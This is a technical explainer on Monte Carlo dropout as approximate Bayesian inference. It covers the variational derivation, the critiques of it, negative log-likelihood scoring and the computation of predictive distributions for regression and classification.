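# Monte Carlo dropout as approximate Bayesian inference, and choosing the dropout rate by validation likelihood

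## Dropout, Bayesian neural networks and the log-likelihood score

Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) estimates the uncertainty in a neural network's predictions. A neural network consists of layers of units, each of which applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and training adjusts the weights. Dropout switches off a random subset of the units at each training step. It normally stops when training ends, but MC dropout continues it, runs the same input through the network many times, and uses the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that this procedure approximates Bayesian inference. The size of the spread depends heavily on the dropout rate, the share of units switched off. A common way to set the rate is to try several values and keep the one under which held-out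 data are most probable.

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, called a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive numbers that sum to one. People commonly read the largest of these as the network's confidence, but it can be high even for inputs that the training data tell us nothing about. Gal and Ghahramani sketched a two-class problem whose training data lie in a narrow band, where a point far outside the band gets class 1 with probability 1.

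Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a large class of ReLU networks become highly confident far from the training data in almost every direction. A ReLU unit outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of such units divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear (plus a constant) within each one. An input that moves outward along a straight line eventually enters a region that extends to infinity, and from there the gap between the top two logits grows in proportion to distance. If the gap in a two-class problem grows by 2 per unit of distance, the softmax gives the leading class 0.88 at distance 1 and 0.99995 at distance 5. Dividing all logits by a constant, a popular fix for overconfidence, only means that the network reaches the same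 confidence farther out. The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values can't, so for images the theorem is more of a warning than a direct result.

*Noise reduction in BERT NER models for clinical entity extraction* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Pearce and colleagues that unfamiliar inputs often produce the same final-layer features as familiar ones, and that this overlap harms the uncertainty estimate more than extreme softmax values do. Extrapolation may therefore not be the main problem. One common remedy is to train the model to be less confident on stand-ins for unfamiliar inputs, as Hein and colleagues did with noise images. The Bayesian remedy is to use more than one setting of the weights.

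### Standard dropout

Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues (2012) introduced dropout in *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* to reduce overfitting, where a network fits its training examples closely but does worse on new ones. They attributed overfitting to units that are useful only in combination with particular other units. To prevent this, they omitted each hidden unit with probability 0.5 each time they presented a training example, so that no unit could rely on other units being present.

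In symbols, let h be the vector of a layer's outputs and p the dropout rate. Each training pass draws a fresh mask m, a vector of zeros and ones in which each entry is 1 with probability 1 − p, and replaces h by

h̃ = (m ∘ h) / (1 − p),

where ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The division keeps the average signal constant. Take a unit that outputs 3 under p = 0.2. It passes on 3.75 in 80% of passes and 0 in the rest, which averages to 3. At test time, standard practice drops nothing and the unit passes on 3. The 2012 version put the correction at the other end: training left the surviving outputs alone, and the test-time network halved its outgoing weights, since twice as many units were active. Labach, Salehinejad and Valaee (2019), in *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, treat the two forms as equivalent.

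A network with n droppable units contains 2ⁿ "thinned" networks, one per mask, all sharing the same weights. At test time, the full network is used to approximate their average. Hinton and colleagues noted that with one hidden layer and a softmax output, the full network's probabilities exactly equal the geometric mean of the thinned networks' probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. In deeper networks this is an approximation that works well in practice. In both cases the output is a single set of probabilities, which doesn't show how much the thinned networks disagreed, and MC dropout is meant to recover that information.

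Dropout worked as regularisation. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images, the best published standard network without special tricks made 160 errors. Hinton and colleagues reduced this to about 130 with dropout on the hidden units, and to about 110 when they also dropped 20% of the input pixels. On a 1,000-class photograph benchmark, dropout in one layer cut the error rate from 48.6% to 42.4%. These were records in 2012 and are now of historical interest. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014), a longer treatment, found that dropping half the hidden units and a fifth of the inputs was often the best setting.

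Here p always means the probability that a unit is dropped. Labach and colleagues use p the same way, but Srivastava and colleagues use it for the probability of keeping a unit. Gal and Ghahramani's formulas also use p for the keep probability, although their experiments quote "dropout probabilities" of 0.1 and 0.2 in the dropping sense. The two conventions agree at p = 0.5, which hides mistakes. Gal and Ghahramani's formula for the noise level in regression has the keep probability as a factor, so a reader who uses 0.1 instead of 0.9 gets a noise variance nine times too large.

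### Bayesian neural networks

Ordinary training ends with one value for each weight. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights instead. Write w for all the weights together, D for the training data, and capital P for probabilities and densities, to keep them apart from the dropout rate. The prior P(w) describes which weights are plausible before any data, typically a bell curve around zero for each weight. The likelihood P(D | w) is the probability that a network with weights w gives to the observed outputs. Bayes' rule combines them into the posterior:

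P(w | D) = P(D | w) P(w) / P(D).

To predict the output y for a new input x, the network averages over every setting of the weights, each counted according to its posterior probability:

P(y | x, D) = ∫ P(y | x, w) P(w | D) dw.

The predictive distribution averages the predictions of all possible weight settings, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If only two weight settings were possible, with posterior probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and they gave "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the predicted probability of "cat" would be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69.

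Comparing predictions across weight settings helps separate two kinds of uncertainty that a single softmax output does not distinguish. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data, and more data of the same kind does not reduce it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the function itself, and more data should reduce it. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrates the first with repeated readings of a ruler, which differ however often one measures, and the second with a classifier trained on 100 dogs and one cat. Either kind can lead a predictive distribution to give two classes 0.5 each. Every plausible weight setting might give 0.5, as it should for a fair coin, or half of the posterior might give the first class probability 1 while the other half gives it 0, in which case a few more examples might settle the matter. The averaged probability is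 the same in both cases, so only the spread across weight settings distinguishes them.

Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network of useful size. The denominator P(D) is an integral of P(D | w) P(w) over all weights, and it has no closed form because the network is nonlinear. Approximating the integral on a grid is also infeasible, since ten values for each of just 100 weights would give 10¹⁰⁰ points, and practical networks have millions of weights or more.

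Approximations fall into two families. Sampling methods draw weight settings from the posterior by a guided random walk, which requires computing P(D | w) P(w) but not P(D). These methods were long too slow for large networks, but Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that once the walk has a good starting point, sampling now takes about as long as the ordinary training before it. They cite an image classifier with 11.2 million weights whose average log-probability on the correct test labels was −0.26 with sampling, against −0.30 for a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks trained separately from different random starts. The exact integral is still intractable, but sampling can now approximate it well at moderate scale. In 2015 it mostly could not, so a method that needed no change to existing networks was appealing.

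### Variational inference

The other family of methods, variational inference, turns the integral into an optimisation problem. It picks a set of simple distributions q(w) and searches for the one closest to the posterior. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q ‖ r) = ∫ q(w) log [q(w) / r(w)] dw, which is zero when q and r are the same distribution and positive otherwise.

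At first sight this is no help, because the posterior sits inside the KL divergence and contains the unknown P(D). But substituting Bayes' rule for the posterior and rearranging gives

log P(D) = ELBO(q) + KL(q ‖ posterior),

ELBO(q) = E_q[log P(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior),

where E_q means the average over weights drawn from q. The left-hand side does not depend on q. Any change to q that raises the ELBO must therefore lower the divergence from the posterior by the same amount, and nothing in the ELBO requires P(D). Since the divergence cannot be negative, the ELBO never exceeds log P(D), the log of the "evidence", hence the name evidence lower bound. Its first term rewards weights that explain the data. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in the appendix to their paper, describe the second as a guard against overfitting, because it keeps q near the prior.

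The optimisation can only search within the chosen family. If no member of the family resembles the posterior, even the best member is a poor approximation, and we cannot tell from the ELBO how poor because log P(D) is unknown. Most of the dispute over MC dropout concerns this limitation, because its q is an unusual distribution over weights, generated by random masks.

### Negative log-likelihood

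Any method that outputs a distribution needs a score for the whole distribution, usually the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed outcome. A lower NLL is better. Many papers leave out the minus sign and report the log-likelihood, for which higher is better.

For classification, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a prediction is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the correct class. A probability of 0.5 scores −log 0.5 = 0.69, while 0.99 scores 0.01 and 0.01 scores 4.61. Confident errors are penalized heavily because the logarithm falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, whereas extra confidence in a correct answer can improve the score only slightly. For example, two models that each classify nine of ten images correctly in a two-class task have the same accuracy but can have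 different average NLLs. If the first always gives its chosen class a probability of 0.99, its average is (9 × 0.01 + 4.61) / 10 = 0.47. If the second always gives 0.9, its average is 0.33.

For regression the model outputs a density. With a Gaussian prediction of mean μ and variance σ², the score for an observed y is

NLL = ½ log(2πσ²) + (y − μ)² / (2σ²).

Suppose the observation falls 2 units from the predicted mean. The NLL is 8.23 with σ = 0.5, 2.11 with σ = 2, and 3.24 with σ = 10. The second term is large when a narrow prediction misses, and the first grows as the prediction widens. For a single observation, the NLL is lowest when σ equals the size of the error. Papers on MC dropout often write the formula with the noise precision τ = 1/σ². Densities can exceed 1, so a regression NLL can be negative, and its value changes with the units of y. Some authors, including Valdenegro-Toro,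 drop the constant and the factor ½. This leaves the best μ and σ unchanged, but the resulting values can't be compared with published values that use the full formula.

NLL is a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true distribution and by no other report. The reason is a short identity. If outcomes follow a distribution r and the forecast is q, the expected NLL equals the entropy of r, which no forecast can change, plus KL(r ‖ q), which is zero only when q = r. Suppose it rains on 70% of days:

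| Forecast chance of rain | NLL on a rainy day | NLL on a dry day | Average NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.36 | 1.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 2.30 | 0.76 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.39 |

The forecast that matches the actual frequency of rain gets the best log-likelihood score, and a forecast of 0.99 scores worse than one of 0.5. The last three rows have the same accuracy, because all three amount to predicting rain every day.

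Other scores, such as the Brier score (the squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcome), are also strictly proper. Unlike NLL, the Brier score has an upper limit, so a single very bad prediction cannot dominate the average. Every proper score gives the true distribution the best expected score, but two proper scores can rank imperfect forecasts differently, as *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) points out. Since every real model is imperfect, the choice of score can change which model is selected, and NLL penalizes confident mistakes quite heavily. Propriety concerns expected scores, so a worse forecast can still score better by chance on a small sample.

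### Calibration and the three data sets

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. About 80% of the predictions a calibrated classifier makes with confidence 0.8 are correct, and a calibrated regression model's 90% intervals contain the true value about 90% of the time. The most common summary is the expected calibration error. It is the average gap between mean confidence and accuracy over bins of predictions grouped by confidence, with each bin weighted by its number of predictions.

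Good calibration alone is easy to achieve and may be of little use. A model that is right 90% of the time and assigns 0.9 to every answer has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. NLL improves both when probabilities match frequencies and when the model can tell easy cases from hard ones, which is why *RCProb* (2026) recommends reporting a proper score alongside any calibration measure.

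All of these scores depend on the data used to compute them. The training set is used to fit the weights, and a large network can fit it almost perfectly, so a good score there shows little. The validation set, held out from training, is used to choose settings such as the number of layers or the dropout rate. The option chosen this way has benefited from some luck on that set, so its validation score is slightly optimistic. The final score comes from a third set, the test set, which is not used for fitting or choosing. In their speech and photograph experiments, Hinton and colleagues compared many architectures on a validation set, training each with dropout, and ran the best one on the test set.

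## How dropout training is derived as variational inference

Variational inference needs a family of distributions over the weights and an objective for picking the best member. Gal and Ghahramani built the family from dropout masks. They then argued that dropout training already minimises the negative ELBO for that family, without some constants. If they are right, anyone who has trained a network with dropout has already fitted an approximate posterior. Most of the algebra is uncontroversial, but there are disputes about the term for divergence from the prior and about whether the fitted distribution resembles the posterior.

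### Masks as random weights

Dropout randomises units, while a Bayesian neural network randomises weights, so the derivation starts by translating one into the other. Let h be the row vector of a layer's outputs, m the mask, and M the matrix of weights leading to the next layer, with row k holding the weights that leave unit k. Then

(m ∘ h) M = h (diag(m) M),

where diag(m) is the square matrix with the mask on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The left side switches off units. The right side leaves every unit on and sets whole rows of the weight matrix to zero. Suppose two units output 3 and 2 and connect to an output unit with weights 0.5 and −1, which gives 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. Dropping the second unit changes the result to 1.5, and so does replacing its weight by 0. Each pass through a dropout network is therefore a pass through an ordinary network whose weight matrix is W = diag(m) M, a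 random matrix.

Gal and Ghahramani used the distribution of W as their approximate posterior q. Under q, each row of W equals the corresponding row of M with probability 1 − p and is zero otherwise. The weights leaving a unit are kept or set to zero together, independently of those leaving other units. Fitting q adjusts only M. The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023) points out that the dropout rate stays at the value the user set.

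Using masks to define q adds no parameters to the network. The usual choice for q, an independent Gaussian for every weight, doubles the number of parameters because each weight needs a mean and a variance. *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives this as the reason for using masks in convolutional networks, the image models that apply the same small filters at every position, where doubling the parameters would be impractical.

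One adjustment matters later. The formal derivation does not let a row equal M_k (row k of M) or zero exactly. It gives each possibility a narrow bell curve of width s:

q(w_k) = (1 − p) Normal(M_k, s²) + p Normal(0, s²).

In their appendix, Gal and Ghahramani set s to the smallest scale the computer can represent, 10⁻³³ in their example. A sampled weight is then effectively M_k or zero.

### The two terms of the objective

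With N training examples, variational inference minimises the negative ELBO:

−Σₙ E_q[log P(yₙ | xₙ, W)] + KL(q ‖ prior).

The first term contains an average over all masks, and a network with 1,000 droppable units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Gal and Ghahramani replaced the average with a single draw, using a fresh mask for each data point at each training step, which is exactly what dropout does. The estimate is noisy but unbiased. Suppose a network has one droppable unit, p = 0.5, and the log-likelihood of some example is −0.2 with the unit and −1.0 without it. Each draw gives one of those two values, and draws over many training steps average to the true value of −0.6. Training on small random batches already relies on noisy estimates of this sort, and with a suitable schedule of step sizes it approaches the same limit as training on the exact objective.

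For regression with noise precision τ, the negative log-likelihood of one example is (τ/2)‖y − ŷ‖² plus a constant, where ŷ is the output under the sampled mask. The first term is the squared-error loss times τ. For classification, the negative log-likelihood is the usual softmax loss, and the derivation sets τ to 1.

The second term takes more work. The prior makes every weight an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1/l², where l is the prior length-scale. A large l means small weights and therefore smooth functions, and a small l allows functions that change quickly. The divergence splits into two pieces:

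KL(q ‖ prior) = −E_q[log prior] − entropy(q).

Minus the log of the prior for a row w_k is (l²/2)‖w_k‖² plus a constant. Under q, the squared length of the row is ‖M_k‖² with probability 1 − p and practically zero otherwise, so its average is (1 − p)‖M_k‖². The first piece is therefore ((1 − p)l²/2)‖M_k‖², up to a constant. This is a penalty on the squared size of the weights, which practitioners have long used under the name weight decay.

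The entropy of a mixture of two normal distributions has no closed formula. If the two do not overlap, though, it equals the entropy of the coin flip that chooses between them plus the entropy of a single one. Neither term depends on M_k, so the entropy then has no influence on the training of M. Gal and Ghahramani justified ignoring the overlap by an approximation for wide layers. They assumed that the centres of the distributions are themselves normally distributed, in which case two centres in a space of many dimensions are almost certainly far apart.

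Adding the two terms and dividing by Nτ gives, for regression,

(1/N) Σₙ ½‖yₙ − ŷₙ‖² + λ‖M‖², with λ = (1 − p) l² / (2Nτ),

where ‖M‖² is the sum of all squared weights. This is the ordinary dropout loss with weight decay λ. Networks with several layers have one penalty per layer, and the biases get a similar penalty without the factor 1 − p.

The two losses match as functions of M when p is fixed. The derivation drops the entropy of the coin flip as a constant, but that entropy depends on p. So people cannot use the dropout loss to compare dropout rates, even if they accept every step above.

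The match also requires dropout before every weight layer. Gal and Ghahramani wrote in the main paper that they made no simplifying assumptions about how people use dropout, but they acknowledged in the appendix that practitioners seldom apply it before every layer and that a layer without dropout gets a single point estimate. A network with dropout only before its last layer has an approximate posterior for that layer's weights alone.

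### Weight decay, length-scale and noise

Solving the formula for the noise precision gives the identity that makes MC dropout usable for regression:

τ = (1 − p) l² / (2Nλ).

With p = 0.1, l = 1, N = 1,000 training points and λ = 0.0001, 2Nλ = 0.2 and τ = 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5. The implied noise variance is 1/4.5 = 0.22, a standard deviation of 0.47 in the units of the target. The user typically chooses λ by testing several values on held-out data, chooses l based on how fast they expect the function to vary, and then calculates τ.

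The weak point is l, because it is squared and few people can judge its value. With l = 2 in the same example, τ is 18 and the noise standard deviation falls to 0.24. With l = 0.5, it rises to 0.94. Training is identical in all three cases because the loss contains only λ, yet the predicted intervals differ by up to a factor of four. Under the identity, collecting ten times as much data without changing λ amounts to assuming that the noise precision is ten times lower. If the noise has not changed, λ should shrink in proportion to 1/N.

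Several conventions change the constants:

- The identity assumes masks that zero some units and leave the others alone. Most current software divides the surviving outputs by 1 − p, so the weights it stores are (1 − p) times M. If the weight decay applies to the stored weights, the identity becomes τ = l² / (2Nλ(1 − p)). The two versions differ by a factor of 1.23 at p = 0.1 and a factor of 4 at p = 0.5.
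- The 2 in the denominator comes from the ½ in the squared-error loss. For a loss without the ½, the 2 disappears.
- All layers share one τ, so (1 − p) l² / λ must come out the same for each. With a single λ for the whole network, a 20% rate on the inputs and 50% on the hidden units, the squared length-scale of the hidden layer has to be 1.6 times that of the input layer.

Classification has no noise precision to find, so the identity instead fixes the prior through l² = 2Nλ / (1 − p). With N = 60,000, λ = 0.0001 and p = 0.5, l² is 24, so the prior gives each weight a standard deviation of about 0.2. A user who chooses λ for its effect on accuracy also sets this prior, probably without checking it.

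### The link to deep Gaussian processes

Gal and Ghahramani presented their result as one about deep Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions under which the function's values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A covariance function determines how closely the values at two inputs move together. They chose the covariance function

C(x, x′) = ∫ P(w) P(b) f(w·x + b) f(w·x′ + b) dw db,

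where f is the network's nonlinearity, such as ReLU. If we estimate this integral by averaging over K random draws of w and b, the result is the covariance of a network with one hidden layer of K units and random Gaussian weights. Each hidden unit is one draw. A deep Gaussian process feeds the output of one process into the next, and each process turns into a layer of the network in the same way. For the layers after the first, Gal and Ghahramani had to switch to a different covariance function so that the result would match a dropout network, and they estimated its integral from a single draw.

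The claim is therefore narrower than "mathematically equivalent" in Gal and Ghahramani's abstract might suggest. Dropout training minimises the divergence between q and the posterior of a Bayesian neural network with Gaussian priors. That network itself approximates a deep Gaussian process. The argument doesn't need the Gaussian process, and Gal and Ghahramani left it out when they extended the argument to convolutional networks, some of which may not correspond to any Gaussian process.

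The link to Gaussian processes does explain what shapes the uncertainty. The nonlinearity and the prior over weights together set the covariance function, which largely determines how uncertainty grows away from the data. In the appendix, Gal and Ghahramani reason that a Gaussian process's uncertainty is not calibrated because it depends on the chosen covariance function, and they conclude that dropout's uncertainty is not calibrated either.

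### An undefined divergence

The derivation relies heavily on the narrow bell curves in q. Without them, q puts probability p on the single point 0 and probability 1 − p on the single point M_k. A Gaussian prior gives zero probability to any single point, and so does the posterior that follows from it. KL(q ‖ r) exists only if q gives zero probability to every set to which r gives zero probability. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, pointed out that the divergence of this q from the posterior is therefore undefined, so standard variational inference cannot be applied. Ghahramani also co-wrote the original derivation.

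Widening the points into bell curves makes the divergence finite, but its value then depends on the width. Consider a single weight with p = 0.5 and a standard Gaussian prior (l = 1), and compare a q that keeps the value 2 with a q that keeps the value 1:

| Width s | KL, kept value 2 | KL, kept value 1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.11 | 1.36 | 0.75 |
| 0.001 | 6.71 | 5.96 | 0.75 |
| 10⁻³³ | 75.79 | 75.04 | 0.75 |

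Both divergences grow without limit as s shrinks, but the difference between them stays constant. It equals the difference in weight decay, ((1 − p) l²/2)(2² − 1²) = 0.75. The method works because training depends only on such differences.

Hron and colleagues made this rigorous. Gal had by then proposed a second repair, which keeps the exact points but rounds both q and the prior to a shared finite grid of values. The two repairs look unrelated, and it was unclear why they should lead to the same training loss. Hron and colleagues proved that, as the bell curves narrow or the grid gets finer, both divergences approach the same limit once a growing constant is subtracted. The constant is the same for every q of the same type, so it has no effect on the choice of M. They called the limit the quasi-KL divergence:

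QKL(q ‖ r) = E_q[log (q(w) / r(w))],

where q(w) is the probability of the point w and r(w) is the density of r there. In the example above it is 1.23 for the kept value 2 and 0.48 for the kept value 1, again 0.75 apart.

Dropout training with weight decay minimises a well-defined quantity, the quasi-KL. The proof does not need Gal and Ghahramani's assumption that the centres are normally distributed, which is not guaranteed as training moves them. Hron and colleagues also gave an example in which minimising the quasi-KL produces a sensible result. When q is a Gaussian confined to a few directions and the target is a full Gaussian, the best q lies along the directions in which the target varies most, which is the solution of principal component analysis. So minimising the quasi-KL at least pushes q towards regions where the posterior is dense.

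The quasi-KL compares a probability with a density, so it is not a true divergence. It can be negative, and its minimum need not be zero. More seriously, the objective built from it is no longer a lower bound on the log evidence, log P(D). Keeping the bell curves preserves the bound but makes it useless, because at s = 10⁻³³ the bound is about 76 lower per weight, or 76 million lower for a network with a million weights. Without a meaningful bound, there is no good reason to choose prior settings such as the length-scale by maximising the objective, because the maximum may only mark the settings under which q fits best. Hron and colleagues suggested that this might explain why practitioners have had to find such settings by grid search on validation data. They left open whether the fitted q is a good approximation to the posterior.

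The same paper separately criticises variational Gaussian dropout, a 2015 relative of MC dropout that multiplies weights by Gaussian noise and uses a prior density proportional to 1/|w|. Hron and colleagues showed that with this prior the posterior generally cannot be normalised, so there is no posterior to approximate. Dropout with a Gaussian prior does not have this problem.

### Point masses that the masks put in place

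Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argued in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that even when the objective is well defined, its optimum can be poor because of the variational family itself. With P weights and a mask entry for each, q consists of 2ᴾ point masses. Training chooses only the full weight vector. Every other point is a copy of it with some coordinates set to zero, and the dropout rate sets the probability of each point. So q always has many separate peaks, even when the posterior has one, and the data do not affect how the other peaks are arranged around the full weight vector.

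They illustrated this with a model that can be solved exactly. Its output is a weighted sum of ten radial basis functions, which are bumps centred at evenly spaced points, and the true weights are drawn from a standard Gaussian. The observations carry Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation of 0.25. Since the model is linear in its weights, the exact posterior is a Gaussian with a known formula. MC dropout gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible functions. None of them is the true one, so q gives the true weights zero probability, and the divergence of the exact posterior from q is infinite. The same is true of an ordinary point estimate. The divergence is 3.19 for an approximation with an independent Gaussian for each weight, and 0.84 for a Gaussian that includes the correlations between all the weights.

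The zero doesn't show that dropout is a bad approximation. A thousand draws from the exact posterior would also miss the true weights and get the same infinite divergence, yet nobody would call them a bad approximation. Any method that ends in a finite list of weight settings fails this test if we treat the list as the final distribution, including the sampling methods that many regard as the gold standard, so the test can't separate good lists from bad ones. It also doesn't measure predictions, which add observation noise to each function and so give positive density to every outcome.

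A second possible reply is that Le Folgoc and colleagues mask each weight separately, a variant known as DropConnect, while standard dropout masks units and so removes all of a unit's outgoing weights together. Masking units greatly reduces the number of point masses in a large network. It makes no difference in the ten-weight example, because each basis function has exactly one outgoing weight, so dropping the weight is the same as dropping the unit.

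The point about location survives both replies. As one takes more draws from the exact posterior, the list fills in the posterior. As one takes more masks, the list fills in the same 1,024 points. Suppose the data have pinned one weight down to 1 with a standard deviation of 0.05. With p = 0.1, one pass in ten still sets that weight to 0, which is 20 standard deviations away. In a one-layer linear model the variance of the output comes to

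p(1 − p) Σ_k M_k² φ_k(x)²,

where φ_k(x) is the value of basis function k at x. The amount of data and the noise level appear only through their effect on M, whereas the exact posterior variance depends on them directly. One consequence is that the spread need not shrink as data accumulate.

The ten-weight linear model is probably the hardest case for dropout, though. In a deep network, the variation that masks cause in early layers passes through later layers, and training can adjust those layers to damp the variation in some regions of the input space and amplify it in others. The same fixed distribution over masks can therefore produce many distributions over functions. How well training exploits this flexibility in real networks has to be tested by experiment on those networks.

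*Bayesian Learning in Structural Dynamics* (2025), a review, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that a Gaussian or Bernoulli q is too simple to capture the several peaks of a real network's posterior. The two complaints are compatible because dropout's enormous number of peaks surround one trained solution in a fixed pattern, while the posterior's peaks can lie at quite different solutions. The review nonetheless presents dropout training and variational inference as equivalent, as many textbook-style accounts still do.

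### The same loss without an approximate posterior

Le Folgoc and colleagues proposed another way to read the procedure. Treat the masks as part of the model: each weight comes with an on/off switch, and the prior sets the switch to off with probability p. This is a prior in favour of sparse networks. Dropout then finds a single best value for the weights and draws the switches from their prior. The data never update the switches. In a full Bayesian treatment they would. Suppose removing a certain unit makes the training data 100 times less probable. With p = 0.1, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the unit is off at

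(0.1 × 0.01) / (0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.001.

MC dropout still switches the unit off in 10% of passes. On this reading, the spread of the predictions measures how sensitive the trained network is to randomly losing units, and it reflects the data only to the extent that training has changed that sensitivity.

Melis, Blundell and colleagues (2018), in *Pushing the Bounds of Dropout*, had reached a similar place by working from the loss. They put a Gaussian prior on M, made the masks part of the model, and looked for the single most probable M given the data. Because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, the log posterior of M satisfies

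log P(M | D) ≥ Σₙ E_masks[log P(yₙ | xₙ, W)] + log P(M) − constant.

The right-hand side is the dropout objective again. In the earlier example with log-likelihoods of −0.2 and −1.0, the average of the logarithms is −0.6, and the logarithm of the average probability is −0.52. Dropout training maximises the average of the logarithms, which is the smaller of the two. The only change from the variational version is that the weight-decay term loses its factor 1 − p, which can be absorbed into λ because people tune λ freely. You therefore cannot tell from the loss alone whether it came from an approximate posterior over weights or from a point estimate in a model with random masks.

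Melis and colleagues also showed that the same objective is a lower bound for a whole family of models that share M and differ in how they combine the masks into a prediction. The family includes the ordinary network with all units on, for which the bound is exact. They concluded that dropout primarily trains this deterministic network. On the training set of the Penn Treebank, a small language-modelling benchmark, the average loss fell steadily from 2.878 with masks at the training rate to 2.731 with no masks. This supports their account of what training optimises, but it is weaker evidence against the Bayesian reading, because an average over plausible weights should fit the training data less tightly than the single best setting.

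Their other argument seems harder to answer. If q were only an approximation to the posterior, a more flexible q should be better, because it could get closer to the posterior. But in dropout, a more flexible q might ruin the regularisation that made dropout useful. The restriction on q provides regularisation that a Bayesian would expect to come from the prior, which suggests that q is part of the model.

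The role of p depends on which reading is used, though its value is not known in advance under either. If q is an approximation, the best p is the one that brings q closest to the posterior, and an objective that bounded the evidence could in principle find it. If the masks are part of the model, p is a modelling choice like the number of layers, and the natural way to choose it is to compare values on held-out data.

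## From repeated forward passes to a predictive distribution

Whether the masks stand for an approximate posterior or are part of the model, a prediction has to average over them. There are far too many masks for an exact average, so MC dropout uses a random sample. For one input x it works like this:

1. Keep the trained weights fixed, and leave dropout on in every layer that had it during training, at the same rate.
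2. Draw a fresh mask for each of those layers and run x through the network.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are T outputs.
4. Average the T predictive distributions.

Everything except dropout should behave as it normally does at test time. This is easy to get wrong because most software has one switch between training mode and test mode, and the quickest way to keep dropout on is to put the whole network in training mode. Many image networks also contain batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales each unit's output using a mean and a variance. It computes these from the current batch of inputs in training mode, but uses averages stored during training in test mode. If it stays in training mode, the prediction for one input depends on the other inputs in its batch, and most software also overwrites the stored averages. Batch normalisation must therefore stay in test mode, and only the dropout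 layers should run in training mode.

Gal and Ghahramani draw new masks for every input as well as for every pass. This works when each prediction is used separately. To predict a total, such as electricity demand summed over 24 hourly forecasts, all 24 inputs need the same masks within a pass so that the pass corresponds to one setting of the weights. With separate masks, the deviations partly cancel in the sum, and the total usually looks more certain than it should.

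### Regression

Each pass predicts a bell curve centred on its own output ŷ_t, with the noise variance 1/τ. The estimated predictive distribution is an equal mixture of these T curves, with

mean = (1/T) Σ_t ŷ_t,

variance = 1/τ + (1/T) Σ_t (ŷ_t − mean)².

The noise term 1/τ is the aleatoric part of the variance, and the spread across passes is the epistemic part. For example, if τ = 4 and four passes output 0.4, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.4, the mean is 0.9, the spread is 0.13, and the total variance is 0.25 + 0.13 = 0.38. *Multi-level Monte Carlo Dropout for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification* (Pim and Pryer, 2026) divides the sum of squared deviations by T − 1 instead of T, which makes the estimated spread correct on average over random masks. That would give a total variance of 0.42 here.

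More passes give a more precise estimate of the spread, but the spread does not shrink as a standard error would. Dividing it by T, as one would to get the error of an average, makes the model look more certain as T grows.

The log-likelihood is the log of the mixture's density at the observed y. For a single output, the NLL is

NLL = −log Σ_t exp(−(τ/2)(y − ŷ_t)²) + log T + ½ log 2π − ½ log τ.

If y = 1.0 in the example, the four exponents are −0.72, −0.08, 0 and −0.32. Their exponentials sum to 3.14, whose log is 1.14, so the NLL is −1.14 + 1.39 + 0.92 − 0.69 ≈ 0.47. Software computes this log with an operation called log-sum-exp, which factors out the largest term first to keep the sum from rounding to zero. With τ = 100 and an error of 4, the exponent is −800, and a computer rounds its exponential to zero. If every term rounds to zero, the log of the sum is −∞.

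A single Gaussian with the mixture's mean and variance can approximate the mixture's NLL. In the example it gives 0.45, which is close. The approximation fails when the passes form clusters, and Gal and Ghahramani expected the predictive distribution to have many peaks. Suppose half the passes output 0 and half output 4, again with τ = 4. For an observation of 2, which is far from both outputs, the NLL is 8.23 under the mixture but only 1.64 under the Gaussian. For an observation of 4, it is 0.92 under the mixture and 2.11 under the Gaussian.

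### Classification

Each pass gives a vector of softmax probabilities. The prediction is their average, and the NLL is minus the log of the average probability for the correct class. If three passes give the correct class 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the NLL is 0.51.

Taking the log of each pass before averaging gives a different result, (0.11 + 0.51 + 1.20)/3 = 0.61. The literature calls both versions NLL. *Entropic Mirror Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on sampling methods, defines the test NLL as the average of the per-sample logs, which would give the regression example a score of 0.51 instead of 0.47. Averaging the logs never gives a lower NLL than taking the log of the average. It measures how well a typical single pass predicts, whereas the log of the average measures the prediction the user receives. Published figures are comparable only if the papers used the same order.

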